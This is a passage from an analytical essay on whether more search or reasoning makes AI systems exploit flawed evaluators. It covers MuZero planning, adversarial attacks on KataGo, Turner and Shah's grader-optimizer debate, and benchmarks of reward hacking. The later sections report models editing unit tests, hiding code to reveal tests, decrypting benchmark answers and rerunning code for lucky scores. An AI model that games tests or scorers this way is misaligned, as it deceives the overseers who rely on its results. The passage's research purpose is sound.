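The learned policy therefore provides the kind of protection that NO CORRECTION assumes is missing, by keeping the search among plans that the model can predict reasonably well. This also limits how much planning can improve the agent, because a plan much better than the agent's usual behavior may lie where the model is unreliable.

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measured how much MuZero gains from deeper planning. The researchers tested it on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robot control, Sokoban and 9×9 Go, scaling scores so that random behavior gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100. A version that looked only one step ahead got a median score of 46.7. Using deeper search only to compute what the policy should learn raised the median to 68.5, and using it only to choose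 actions during training raised it to 66.7.

Planning helped most during learning, and deep planning was often unnecessary. Looking two steps ahead worked surprisingly well even in Go. With a good enough model, planning also helped agents handle situations slightly different from those in training, but planning alone did not make them good at handling new ones. AlphaGo Zero's large benefit from search during play is consistent with these results, because that program knew the exact rules and played on a full-sized board.

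Hamrick and colleagues mention earlier studies that disagreed about depth. In some, long simulations hurt performance because the model's errors accumulated, while in others performance kept improving as the search went deeper. In 2019, Michael Janner and colleagues proposed keeping simulations short to limit the accumulation of errors. Their agent starts each simulation from a state it has visited, simulates only a few steps, and trains its policy on the results. At 95 percent accuracy per step, cutting a simulation from twenty steps to five raises its chance of being entirely right from 36 to 77 percent. But the agent still has to estimate the value of everything after the last simulated step. Shorter simulations therefore reduce errors from the world model but make the agent rely more on its value function, which helps only if the value function is more accurate than the world model.

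A more recent approach restricts which plans the search can consider. *VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) studies agents that learn to reach goals only from a fixed set of recordings. Planners that adjust the actions directly soon propose actions unlike any in the recordings, and the planner can mistakenly score these too highly. Hu and Xu instead train a policy that turns random numbers into short sequences of actions close to the recorded behavior. Their planner searches over the random numbers, so every candidate comes from the policy. The method resembles a quantilizer but lacks its guarantee.

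Hu and Xu also train their world model to predict how far the agent is from its goal, but do not require it to predict the next state accurately. They compared the whole system with methods that have no world model, excluding those that split a task into subgoals. Its success rate was 63.2 percent across 17 simulated datasets in which the agent receives the state directly, compared with 32.9 percent for the strongest of these methods. Across 13 datasets that use images, it was 37.6 percent, compared with 27.5 percent. The model predicted the next state far less accurately than a model trained to do so, but adding that training lowered the success rate.

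A model can therefore be wrong about most details and still rank plans well. The mistakes that matter for the ERROR premise are those that rank a bad plan above a good one. Hu and Xu changed several things at once, so it is unclear from the success rates how much of the improvement came from restricting the search.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Go programs can directly test whether more search overcomes a flaw in an evaluator, because they search using the exact rules and the game ends with a definite result. In Go, players place stones on a board and capture groups by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program at the time, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained an adversary by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo, and let it query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

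The adversary learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It played Go poorly enough overall that even amateurs could beat it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

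Wang and colleagues measured KataGo's search in visits, roughly the number of simulations it runs before each move. The adversary won every game in a test against KataGo without search, and 97 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. It won 82 percent against a million visits and 72 percent against ten million. Each of the last two figures comes from only 50 games, so the size of the drop between them is uncertain. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

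More search made KataGo harder to beat, so these games do not support the strong form of SELECTION. An opponent, not KataGo's own search, found the flaw and steered the game towards it, which makes this an adversarial Goodhart effect. But the results give less reason to expect that a system will discover its evaluator's mistakes by searching for longer. One likely reason is that KataGo's network also guides its search. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search will tend to neglect the moves that would capture it, and may reach them only when the ring is already lost.

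KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained such rings. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary, but the adversary began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried their own defense, training KataGo and an adversary against each other in nine rounds.

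| Program under attack | Adversary's win rate with less search | Adversary's win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds, final adversary | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
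| KataGo after nine rounds, newly trained adversary | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |

The rows use different adversaries, so they do not show whether KataGo became safer from year to year. Within each row, the adversary won less often when KataGo searched more, but the size of the effect varied greatly. Eight times as much search almost eliminated the weakness in the last row, while in the row above it the adversary still won 42 percent of games when KataGo searched sixteen times as much. Both of these adversaries attacked the same program by capturing a ring, so more search can have very different effects on even closely related attacks.

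Extra search normally makes a Go program much stronger, so the adversaries' win rates should fall somewhat as the program searches more. Tseng and colleagues therefore compared this fall with how quickly a program improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. Every defended program improved more slowly against the strongest adversaries than a program does against such a copy.

Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program that used a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, which is designed to detect local patterns. The program was weaker than KataGo, playing at about the level of top human professionals, and an adversary using the ring attack beat it in 78 percent of games even at 65,536 visits. The type of network therefore does not explain the flaw. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from training by self-play, in which a program only meets opponents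 that share its blind spots. A human player could defend against most of these attacks simply by capturing the adversary's small group inside the ring before the ring was surrounded.

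## Whether an agent's values are the target of its search or guide it

According to the NO CORRECTION premise, nothing in a system steers it away from plans whose scores are wrong. In a series of essays in late 2022, Turner argued that this is true of only some agents. An agent that aims for high evaluations will look for plans that fool its evaluator. But an agent can also use its values to decide which plans to consider, and then it has a reason to avoid plans that would fool it.

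### Values as influences on decisions

Turner's argument draws on shard theory, a hypothesis he developed with Pope about how people and trained networks acquire values. Filan (2023), interviewing Pope on AXRP, asked whether superhuman AI would be a ruthless maximizer or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". A shard is one of these desires, a learned influence on decisions that is active only in some situations.

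Someone who values candy, for example, might have one rule that makes them grab candy when they see it, another that makes them plan to get some when they are hungry and it is within reach, and a third that makes them salivate when they hear the word. Turner imagines a few thousand such rules, built up over tens of thousands of rewarding experiences. If $C$ is the set of mental situations a person can be in, and $A$ is the set of things they can do next, including what to think about, their policy is a mapping

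$$\pi : C \to A,$$

and their values are parts of $\pi$.

On this view, calling a value perfect or imperfect makes little sense, since the person would still like candy without the salivation rule. Maximizing a value also makes little sense, because the rules need not produce a number to maximize. Turner expects the input that most strongly stimulated the candy rules to be something bizarre rather than a life with plenty of candy. Millidge reads shard theory as a theory of amortized agents, but Turner's agents also plan, and his argument is about what they aim for when they plan.

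### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She can make him a "value-child", who cares about working hard and behaving well, or an "evaluation-child", who cares about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well.

At first the two boys act alike. Evaluation-child predicts how his mother would rate each plan for work and for behavior, and picks the plan with the highest total. As he gets smarter, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that involve the teacher. So evaluation-child works a little less and spends more time near the gym. When he is far smarter, he discovers that if he writes a string of runes on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, his model of his mother returns a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child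 may understand his mother just as well, but he has no reason to write the runes, because he values hard work and writing them isn't hard work.

Turner calls an agent like evaluation-child a grader-optimizer, meaning that its main or only aim is to find plans that some evaluator, the grader, rates as highly as possible. An agent can use an evaluator without being a grader-optimizer. For example, if Turner thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he is trying to have fun. He would be a grader-optimizer if his only goal were to find the plan he would rate as most fun, whether or not it was actually fun. The term describes how a trained agent makes decisions, so it does not apply to developers who use a reward model during training.

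Turner accepts the SELECTION premise for grader-optimizers, and for any agent that maximizes over all possible plans. He doubts that any grader could withstand such a search. If the grader were a group of people with enhanced abilities who spent 5,000 years estimating how many diamonds a plan would produce, some of the possible plans would contain a sequence of actions that impairs their judgment and makes them report a huge number. The same problem would arise if the goal were petting dogs or planting flowers, so Turner concludes that it comes from the agent's design, not from the complexity of human values.

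If he is right, several proposals for safe AI won't work. *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans*, the second essay in the series, lists approval-directed agents among them, which choose the actions an overseer would rate highest. A follow-up, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

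### Deciding what to think about

Value-child might still come across a misleading plan by accident and believe in it. Turner's answer depends on reflection, meaning that the agent can predict the effects of its own thinking. Choosing what to think about is a decision, so the agent's values influence it too. His example is an AI that cares about making diamonds:

1. The AI chooses plans by how many diamonds it expects them to lead to.
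2. It could spend its time improving its method of making diamonds. It could also think through, in detail, a plan to build a superintelligence that would persuade anyone who imagined it to build it.
3. The AI predicts that the second line of thought would trick it and lead to few diamonds.
4. It therefore works on its method and never evaluates the persuasive plan.

If $p$ is the persuasive plan, the AI's evaluations might be

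$$\text{eval}(\text{think about } p) = -1, \qquad \text{eval}(p) = \text{the highest possible score}.$$

The AI never makes the second evaluation because the first is low. A grader-optimizer, however, would think about $p$ because of the high score. Turner compares the reflective agent to a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this about himself, he will stay away from the house.

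Turner thinks a reflective agent will still make ordinary mistakes but will not search for its largest ones. He does not claim that reflection removes the optimizer's curse. For example, he might reject the best of three research projects because he was in a bad mood when he considered it, but he doesn't expect to die from a mistake like that.

### A planner that never takes a maximum

In the third essay, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner sketches such an agent in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program:

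1. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing. A world model predicts the consequences, and the agent's diamond shard scores them.
2. A learned generator suggests five changes to the current plan.
3. The agent predicts the consequences of a changed plan and adopts the change if the score goes up.
4. It repeats this until the generator can't find an improvement, and then carries out the plan. The plan might be to run a different kind of search.

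The published code predicts the consequences of the old plan in step 3, so it would never adopt a change. This is evidently a slip. Turner calls the code preliminary and says it probably leaves a lot out.

This planner never considers most possible plans, so an absurd plan with an enormous score does no harm if the generator never suggests it. But improving a plan in small steps gives little protection by itself. Suppose each changed plan were an independent draw from the earlier example, in which one plan in 1,000 has a false score of 10. Over 200 rounds of five suggestions, the planner would have a 63 percent chance of encountering a flawed plan, the same as with best-of-1,000, and it would adopt that plan because nothing else scores as high.

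Protection against flawed plans therefore has to come from a generator that rarely proposes them or a world model that predicts their bad outcomes. There is some evidence that a generator can provide this protection, since MuZero's planning largely failed without its learned policy to guide it.

### Whether the planner still optimizes a score

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, was the most persistent critic in the comments. He thought the pseudocode described an ordinary planner of the kind Turner was arguing against. He asked why it was not a grader-optimizer with the diamond shard as its grader, since the generator and the loop seem to exist only to find changes that raise the shard's score.

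Turner replied with an analogy to gradient descent, which reduces a network's errors step by step but does not behave like a process that picks the best of all possible networks. Pope had pointed him to a comparison between training a 1.4-billion-parameter language model directly and training it to imitate a larger one. Turner says imitation gives lower error, and if so, direct training can't have found the minimum. He argued that a planner that makes local improvements can likewise have very different properties from one that finds the highest-scoring plan possible.

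He also distinguished two things that an agent might predict. Let $W(p)$ be the outcome that the world model predicts for plan $p$. The diamond agent ranks plans by

$$\text{the number of diamonds in } W(p),$$

while a grader-optimizer ranks them by

$$\text{the grader's output in } W(p).$$

In Shah's example, the plan is to study the evaluator and trigger a numerical error that makes its output infinite. The first agent would reject this plan because it produces no diamonds, while the second might well carry it out.

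Shah thought this showed only that the second agent had a bad grader. A good grader would assess the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself, and would give a low score to any plan to look for faults in the grader. Either way, some learned component has to detect the trick, and he saw no reason to expect a world model to be better at this than a grader.

Turner answered that the two agents would also think of different plans. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman think of different ideas, as well as rating ideas differently, because each has spent years learning about what they care about. An AI trained to make diamonds would never have been rewarded for inventing attacks on its own evaluator, so it would rarely think of them. Shah thought this made the question one about training history, which Turner's essays had mostly left out. Turner also admitted that he was still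 "somewhat confused about the exact grader/non-grader-optimizer distinction", and that none of the definitions he had tried was good enough.

Predicting an outcome does seem to differ from predicting a rating, and developers could build either kind of agent. But choosing plans by their predicted outcome protects only against plans that raise the rating without improving that outcome. It doesn't protect against errors in the world model, such as the invented hotel in Lisbon. If the model predicts a lovely stay there, an assistant that plans for a good holiday will choose the hotel just as readily as one that plans for a high score.

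### Values that are slightly wrong

Shah's second objection was that Turner had assumed the hard part was solved, since the mother gets value-child only if she gives him exactly the values she intended. She might instead get "almost-value-child", who values challenges that require hard work, enrolls in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, developers might reward an AI for showing them pictures of diamonds because they mistook the pictures for real diamonds. Or they might reward it for making "pretty, transparent rocks", and it might later fill the universe with clear quartz. These agents pursue the wrong thing without fooling any evaluator, and Shah argued that this is dangerous because, as Turner says, values direct the rest of the agent's intelligence.

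Turner replied that values can differ without disaster. If he likes lattes and his child likes mochas, the child does not search for plans that exploit the difference. He agreed that a superintelligence that valued paperclips and cared nothing for people would be lethal, but he attributed the danger to competition for power and resources, not to the optimizer's curse.

The two were partly talking about different kinds of imperfection. Deleting one of several thousand candy rules leaves an agent that still values candy, whereas an AI that values quartz has the wrong target from the start. Turner's argument covers missing rules well but gives no assurance about a wrong target. In a footnote, Turner quotes Charles Foster's related point that a value training instils in one context may not be active in another where developers need it.

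Foster defended Turner's design in a long exchange with Shah. He argued that to make a grader-optimizer safe, developers must make it care about the grader's output and also build a grader it can't exploit, while for an agent that cares about diamonds, they only need to make it care about the intended thing. Shah replied that both approaches depend on judging the AI's plans accurately, because developers who can't do this will reward the wrong plans in training and instil the wrong values. Foster thought the underlying problem was understanding the AI's internal reasons for its decisions. He agreed that the advantage of Turner's design was not obvious, but he still found it more promising.

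Turner thinks instilling a value is a much smaller task than building a grader that a superintelligence can't fool. Developers who want to instil a value have to reward the right things in the situations the AI meets during training, until it is capable enough to protect its own values. A grader has to be right about every plan a superintelligence could think of. Shah allowed for a similar difference when he said that an 80 percent solution might be enough for instilling values, while a grader-optimizer might need more than 99 percent. If so, Turner's design has an advantage even if both tasks depend on the same skill.

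In one comment Turner summed up how hard he thought each of them considered the two steps:

| Step | Grader-optimizer | Agent guided by its values |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the AI the intended motivation | Turner: very, very hard. Shah: hard | Turner: moderate to hard. Shah: hard |
| Getting good results from an AI with that motivation | Turner: extremely hard. Shah: very hard | Turner: hard. Shah: hard |

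The entries for Shah are Turner's guesses. Shah replied that he would need a clearer definition of a grader-optimizer to say which step of the argument he rejected.

### Knowing one's own errors

A reflective agent can avoid misleading lines of thought only if it can recognize them in advance. Vivek Hebbar, another commenter, suggested how this might work. Suppose the agent is loyal to some ideal standard, and its evaluator is a rough estimate of what meets that standard. When the agent considers the plan "search very widely and take whatever my evaluator scores highest", the evaluator predicts that the search would find plans that score well but fall short of the standard, so it gives the wide search a low score. For the same reason, the agent would welcome a better evaluator.

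Turner liked this account but rejected the ideal standard. He thinks that people have only their shards and that these are enough to explain why someone might want to improve their own judgment. In both versions the agent has to know something about its own weaknesses. Shah concluded that any protection comes from this self-knowledge, which a grader-optimizer could have too.

Self-knowledge works best against kinds of errors that an agent can recognize. A travel assistant that has learned that unusually cheap rooms with no established host are often fraudulent can skip those listings without examining each one. That knowledge doesn't help it spot an invented hotel that looks ordinary. KataGo often detected the danger to its rings only just before it lost them, so it would need other information to tell which positions to distrust.

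The agent must also imagine a plan in enough detail to trigger the values that count against it. Thane Ruthenis, a critic of shard theory, gives the example of someone who is afraid of spiders and accepts a bet to sleep in a haunted house. If they never picture the night in detail, they don't think of spiders, and the fear doesn't affect their decision.

Sometimes the agent can't easily tell whether it is making an error. In one of Shah's examples, an AI that runs fleets of diamond factories finds a process that saves energy but leaves impurities in the stones. Even a tiny saving is worth a lot at that scale, so the AI has a strong incentive to decide that the impure stones still count as diamonds. It never set out to fool itself, but its search for efficiency keeps turning up borderline cases of what counts as a diamond. Turner's argument does not clearly rule out this kind of gradual drift,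 in which each step looks like ordinary good work.

### Whether reflection leads to maximizing

Ruthenis accepts that shards describe how most people behave most of the time, but thinks they describe an early stage. Suppose value-child moves to a tropical island, where he attends school by video and his grandmother keeps baking him cakes. The habits that made him work were tied to his old classroom. To keep working, he has to recognize that hard work is one of his values, make it an explicit goal, and plan around the new distractions.

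Ruthenis expects a highly capable agent to do this with all its values. It would work out what each shard is for, combine the results into a single utility function, and maximize that. He calls such an agent a "wrapper-mind", and thinks the old worry about selection applies again here, because the function may differ greatly from the values it came from. A kind person who starts out wanting to cheer people up, be a good friend and not kill might turn these values into a utilitarian theory and become a well-meaning extremist. *Value Formation* describes the planner he has in mind, a general-purpose search that accepts any goal the world model can represent, so it could serve a combined goal as easily as a simple one.

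One reader replied that the decision to adopt an explicit goal must come from shards the agent already has, and that these would steer the agent away from replacing them. Many children learn not to kill and to be good friends, and few drop those values when they grow up and study philosophy. But people have limited power to change themselves, so this is only modest evidence about an AI that could rewrite its own code.

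Turner raises a similar objection himself, in an imagined conversation with Nate Soares of MIRI. Becoming smarter seems to mean considering more options, which would bring the optimizer's curse back. He answers that an AI that cares about diamonds would not want to become "smart" in a way that made it delude itself, because it would then make fewer diamonds. Shah is less confident, and points out that if people could edit their own brains, some would probably destroy themselves through carelessness. Turner's answer requires the AI to foresee that a particular improvement would mislead it, and an AI might not be able to do so the first time it changes how it thinks.

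Another commenter thought maximizing a learned score was sometimes unavoidable. An AI facing a new problem may have no examples to imitate and no chance to learn by trial and error, so it has to plan with a world model and choose by some learned estimate of success. Turner's planner does this too, in small steps. The tasks people most want advanced AI to help with are often of this kind, and its generator and self-knowledge would have the least experience to draw on there.

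### Soft optimization

Jeremy Gillen argued in January 2023 that soft optimization "makes the value target bigger", meaning that it widens the range of learned values that would lead to acceptable results. A soft optimizer prefers plans with high scores but does not push for the highest score it can find. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted set of plans.

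The bound on quantilizers shows how many more disasters an agent can tolerate among its possible plans if it searches less hard. Suppose a fraction $f$ of ordinary plans are disasters that the evaluator may overrate, and the agent picks at random from the top fraction $q$. Its chance of choosing a disaster is at most $f/q$. To guarantee that this chance is at most 1 percent, an agent that picks from the top 0.1 percent can have no more than one such disaster per 100,000 plans. An agent that picks from the top 10 percent can have one per 1,000. The second agent can tolerate a hundred times as many disasters, but it gives up some of the benefit of searching.

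Gillen at first thought any useful agent must do something equivalent to optimizing against an internal grader, and that Turner and his co-author Garrett Baker had offered no alternative. He withdrew this criticism after Turner pointed him to the later essays. He guessed that Turner's fun-seeking agent was a kind of soft optimizer with extra structure for deciding when to keep optimizing. Turner said his concern was whether the agent optimizes in order to get a high number, and that an agent can achieve its goals well without coming close to a true maximum.

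Turner and Baker doubted that quantilizers could fix grader-optimizers. If the base set weights all possible plans equally, a plan drawn at random from the top fraction might still involve building a hostile superintelligence, and they doubted that any suitable cutoff exists. This problem is less serious when the base set comes from human behavior.

Soft optimization limits the damage from errors the agent doesn't know about, provided disasters are rare in the base set. Turner's agent can search harder, but it has to recognize which lines of thought to avoid. A developer could combine the two designs, for instance by using a generator trained on sensible plans and limiting how strongly the agent selects among its suggestions.

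### Questions of definition and questions for experiment

Part of this dispute is about words. The pseudocode would do the same thing whether or not we say it contains a grader-optimizer. Any choice can be described as maximizing some score, such as one that gives the chosen plan 1 and every other plan 0. Turner's claim that maximizing a value is a type error depends on his definition of a value. Ruthenis avoids the type error by using "value" to mean the explicit goals people form when they study their own behavior. Shah suggested getting past the vocabulary by looking for a story in which a grader-optimizer fails badly and an agent guided by its values has no comparable failure.

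Experiments could settle some of the remaining questions. Foster's model for this is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learns to reach a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent might have learned to seek the coin or to go right, and researchers can find out which by moving the coin. They could likewise train an agent in situations where good outcomes always get high ratings, then test it where a different action gets the high rating without the good outcome. Its choice would show which of the two it had learned to pursue.

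Researchers could test whether the generator protects the agent by giving a planner an evaluator with known flaws and increasing the number of plans it considers. One version would consider plans from the agent's own generator, and the other would consider the same number from a process that searches directly for high scores. Turner's view predicts that the first version will choose flawed plans much less often, even when both consider many plans. If the gap closed as the number of plans grew, the generator would only be delaying the problem.

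In a second test, of self-knowledge, researchers could plant two flaws in the evaluator and let the agent learn about only one of them from experience. If avoiding a flaw depends on the agent's model of its own errors, the agent should avoid the familiar flaw and be misled by the other. An agent that avoided both would be much stronger evidence against NO CORRECTION.

Ruthenis's prediction is harder to test because it concerns agents that can examine and change their own values. Researchers could give a model several commitments that apply in different situations, let it revise them over many rounds, and see whether it merges them into one goal. But if it kept them separate, Ruthenis could reasonably reply that the model was not yet capable enough.

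## Whether more deliberation leads current models to exploit flawed objectives

AI models already exploit mistakes in the way people score their work. For example, a coding assistant might write code that recognizes a faulty test and returns the wrong answer needed to pass it, instead of reporting the fault. If models find such exploits by searching at run time, giving them longer to think should make exploits more common. Such an increase would be some evidence for SELECTION in systems people use. The best way to check is to vary the amount of reasoning within one model, because different models also differ in their training, but few studies have done this.

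### How common the exploits are

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating in *ImpossibleBench* with coding tasks that nobody can complete honestly. They changed the unit tests, which are short programs that check the code, to contradict the written description of the task. For example, a test might require the answer 3 where the description implies 2. They told models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any solution that passed had broken the rules. The benchmark has 349 tasks based on real software repairs and 103 based on programming puzzles. Each task has two versions. One changes a single expected answer, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one.

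GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the repairs with a changed answer and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9 percent of the puzzles with a changed answer. Some of its methods were inventive. When one task required a value to equal two different pieces of text, it created a new type of object that counts as equal to any text. Claude models usually just edited the tests.

Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The estimate depended mostly on how METR counted attempts that exploited bugs or used forbidden methods.

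| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. OpenAI also acknowledges some cheating in the system card, the safety report published with the model, according to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

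These results show that exploits are common, but not that deliberation causes them. Zhong and colleagues ran each reasoning model at only one reasoning setting, and METR's report does not compare settings. When METR excluded the cheating, it had no data left on several of its long tasks, but a long task may simply offer more chances to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), for example, joined steps into chains of different lengths. Exploit rates jumped when chains reached five steps because the fifth and sixth steps were the ones that used hidden data or had the grader recompute a result.

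### More reasoning in the same model

Bondarenko and colleagues showed in 2025 that reasoning models would exploit the specification of a chess task, but they tested only one toy setting. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, most of which did not involve coding. In one, the model must summarize several articles, but one of the files is empty. The model can see that the grading program checks only the format and length of each summary, and it exploits the specification if it invents a summary for the empty file. In another, a sales agent can meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

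Six models were tested at low and high reasoning effort, which for some meant 2,480 and 16,000 tokens. All six exploited the settings more often at high effort, and the effect was strongest in OpenAI's models. For three of the six, the error bars for low and high effort overlapped. If effort made no difference and the models were independent, all six would rise by chance about once in 64 times, but models from the same company are not really independent. Higher effort probably does increase exploitation, but the effect is weak on average.

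The effect also varied a lot by setting. Every model exploited less with more reasoning in at least one setting. In the sales setting, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded invalid sales more often with more reasoning, while the Claude models did so less often. Averaged over all settings, both Claude models had their highest or joint-highest exploit rate with reasoning switched off. This suggests that some exploits are a model's initial response, which a little reasoning can correct.

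Two other comparisons suggest that more deliberation leads to more exploits. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini used more shortcuts on logic problems with each increase in effort. Cursor, a company that sells coding software, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a coding benchmark under standard conditions and under stricter ones designed to prevent cheating. Raising the effort from the second-highest setting to the highest added 2.3 points to the standard score but only 1.4 to the strict one, about 40 percent less. A difference this small could be chance, and Cursor has a competing model.

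*Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026), a secondhand account of a report by Anthropic, describes a model that worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. One such run used about 40.5 million tokens, 38 times the median. Unintended solutions occurred in 0.87 percent of cases when several agents worked together, compared with 0.24 percent with a single agent. The extra computation probably helped the model find the exploit, but a run also gets long when honest methods keep failing, which gives the model more reason to look for another way.

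Effort settings are a crude way to control deliberation. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that they barely changed the length of reasoning on many tasks, and on arithmetic two models wrote about the same amount at every level. Studies that compare effort settings may therefore underestimate the effect of reasoning. The settings could also change something besides length, and *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) calls on companies to specify what each level controls. It also reports that higher effort often raises overall success, but that models can fail tasks at higher effort that they solve at lower effort.

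### Longer reasoning and random mistakes

A model that exploits a flaw should tend to go wrong in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether failures become more systematic or more random as models reason for longer. They sampled each question at least 30 times in most experiments and divided the error into bias, the part that repeats, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The share of the error that is random is

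$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}.$$

The Lisbon assistant's error is all bias if it books the same invented hotel on every attempt, and mostly variance if it makes a different mistake each time.

Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors were more random when the models reasoned longer or took more actions, on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Harder questions take more reasoning, but that doesn't fully explain the pattern. When the researchers split the attempts at each question into longer and shorter ones, errors were more random in the longer ones, although accuracy was similar.

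Giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced the random share of the error for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. A larger budget lets a model check and correct its work, but a trace that is unusually long for a given question may be long because the model got lost. Claims that longer reasoning makes failures more random therefore apply mainly to traces that run long without a larger budget.

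Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, their results are weak evidence about exploits, because they believe the rewards in their tasks had no meaningful flaws to exploit. They say that where the training objective is badly specified, systematic error could come to dominate as models improve. One of their small experiments supports part of this worry. They trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimizer descending a mathematical function, and in larger networks bias shrank faster than variance. The networks seemed to learn the objective before they could pursue it reliably over many steps. If the objective had been wrong, they might have learned it equally fast.

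Longer reasoning can also make a model systematically wrong when there is nothing to exploit. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models to count two items, such as an apple and an orange, after reading irrelevant statistics. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent as its reasoning got longer. DeepSeek R1, with five distractions in the prompt, was right about 70 percent of the time in its shortest answers and 30 percent in its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was much more stable. Longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on several standard arithmetic benchmarks.

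In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor (correlation 0.73), but with more reasoning Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress. A few worked examples largely fixed this. The model had considered more explanations and settled on a worse one, which resembles what SELECTION predicts for a search with a poor evaluator. But the wrong answer earned no reward, so calling this cheating would be misleading. Studies of exploits therefore have to show both that the model's answer is wrong and that it scores well.

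### Search, habit or misunderstanding

A model that exploits a flaw in its objective may have found the exploit by searching at run time, learned it because training rewarded it, or misunderstood what the person wanted. These explanations can overlap, since training could reward a habit of searching for exploits.

There is good evidence that some models find exploits at run time. The BrowseComp case required a series of deductions about one particular test. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a model that measured the same code repeatedly to get a lucky result. Its notes included "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low". In effect, the model ran best-of-n on a noisy scorer, so its score could improve even though the code stayed the same.

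Other results look more like opportunism than thorough search. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five models play Wordle, a word-guessing game, with the solution hidden in the computer's files. The six difficulty levels ranged from an obvious file to an encrypted one deep in a maze of folders, and each model played 30 times per level. Cheating became less common as the file became harder to find, which would also be expected from search. But two models cheated every time at the easiest level and never at any other. They apparently took the answer when it was in plain view and otherwise made no successful attempt to find it.

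Some of the evidence that training creates the habit comes from comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four such pairs and found exploit rates 32 to 170 percent higher after training. Averaged across the models, the rate rose by 301 percent in coding settings and 43 percent in the others. This pattern fits a learned habit, because many of the training tasks involved coding. But reinforcement learning also made the models more capable, and some of the earlier versions couldn't get far enough in a task to cheat. The researchers say they cannot separate exploits learned in training from a general style of reasoning that training encourages.

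*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* provides more direct evidence. It trained a model on logic problems with rewards from an imperfect automatic checker, and tracked the reward a stricter checker would have given. The gap between the two rewards kept growing and reached about 3.5 points after 500 training steps. When the stricter checker supplied the reward, no gap appeared. A flawed reward is therefore enough to teach a model to exploit it, though this doesn't show how often that happened in commercial models. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures one way models could learn to do this. Training that rewards only the final answer gives a guess that passes the check the same reward as a proper derivation, so a model that can't derive the answer does better to guess than to give up.

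Misunderstanding explains some of the cheating on ImpossibleBench, which depended heavily on the instructions. This table covers the tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose prompt → strict prompt, puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Loose prompt → strict prompt, puzzles | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Loose prompt → strict prompt, repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
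| Loose prompt → strict prompt, repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Added a way to flag the task for a person, repairs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Added a way to flag the task for a person, repairs | o3 | 49% | 12% |

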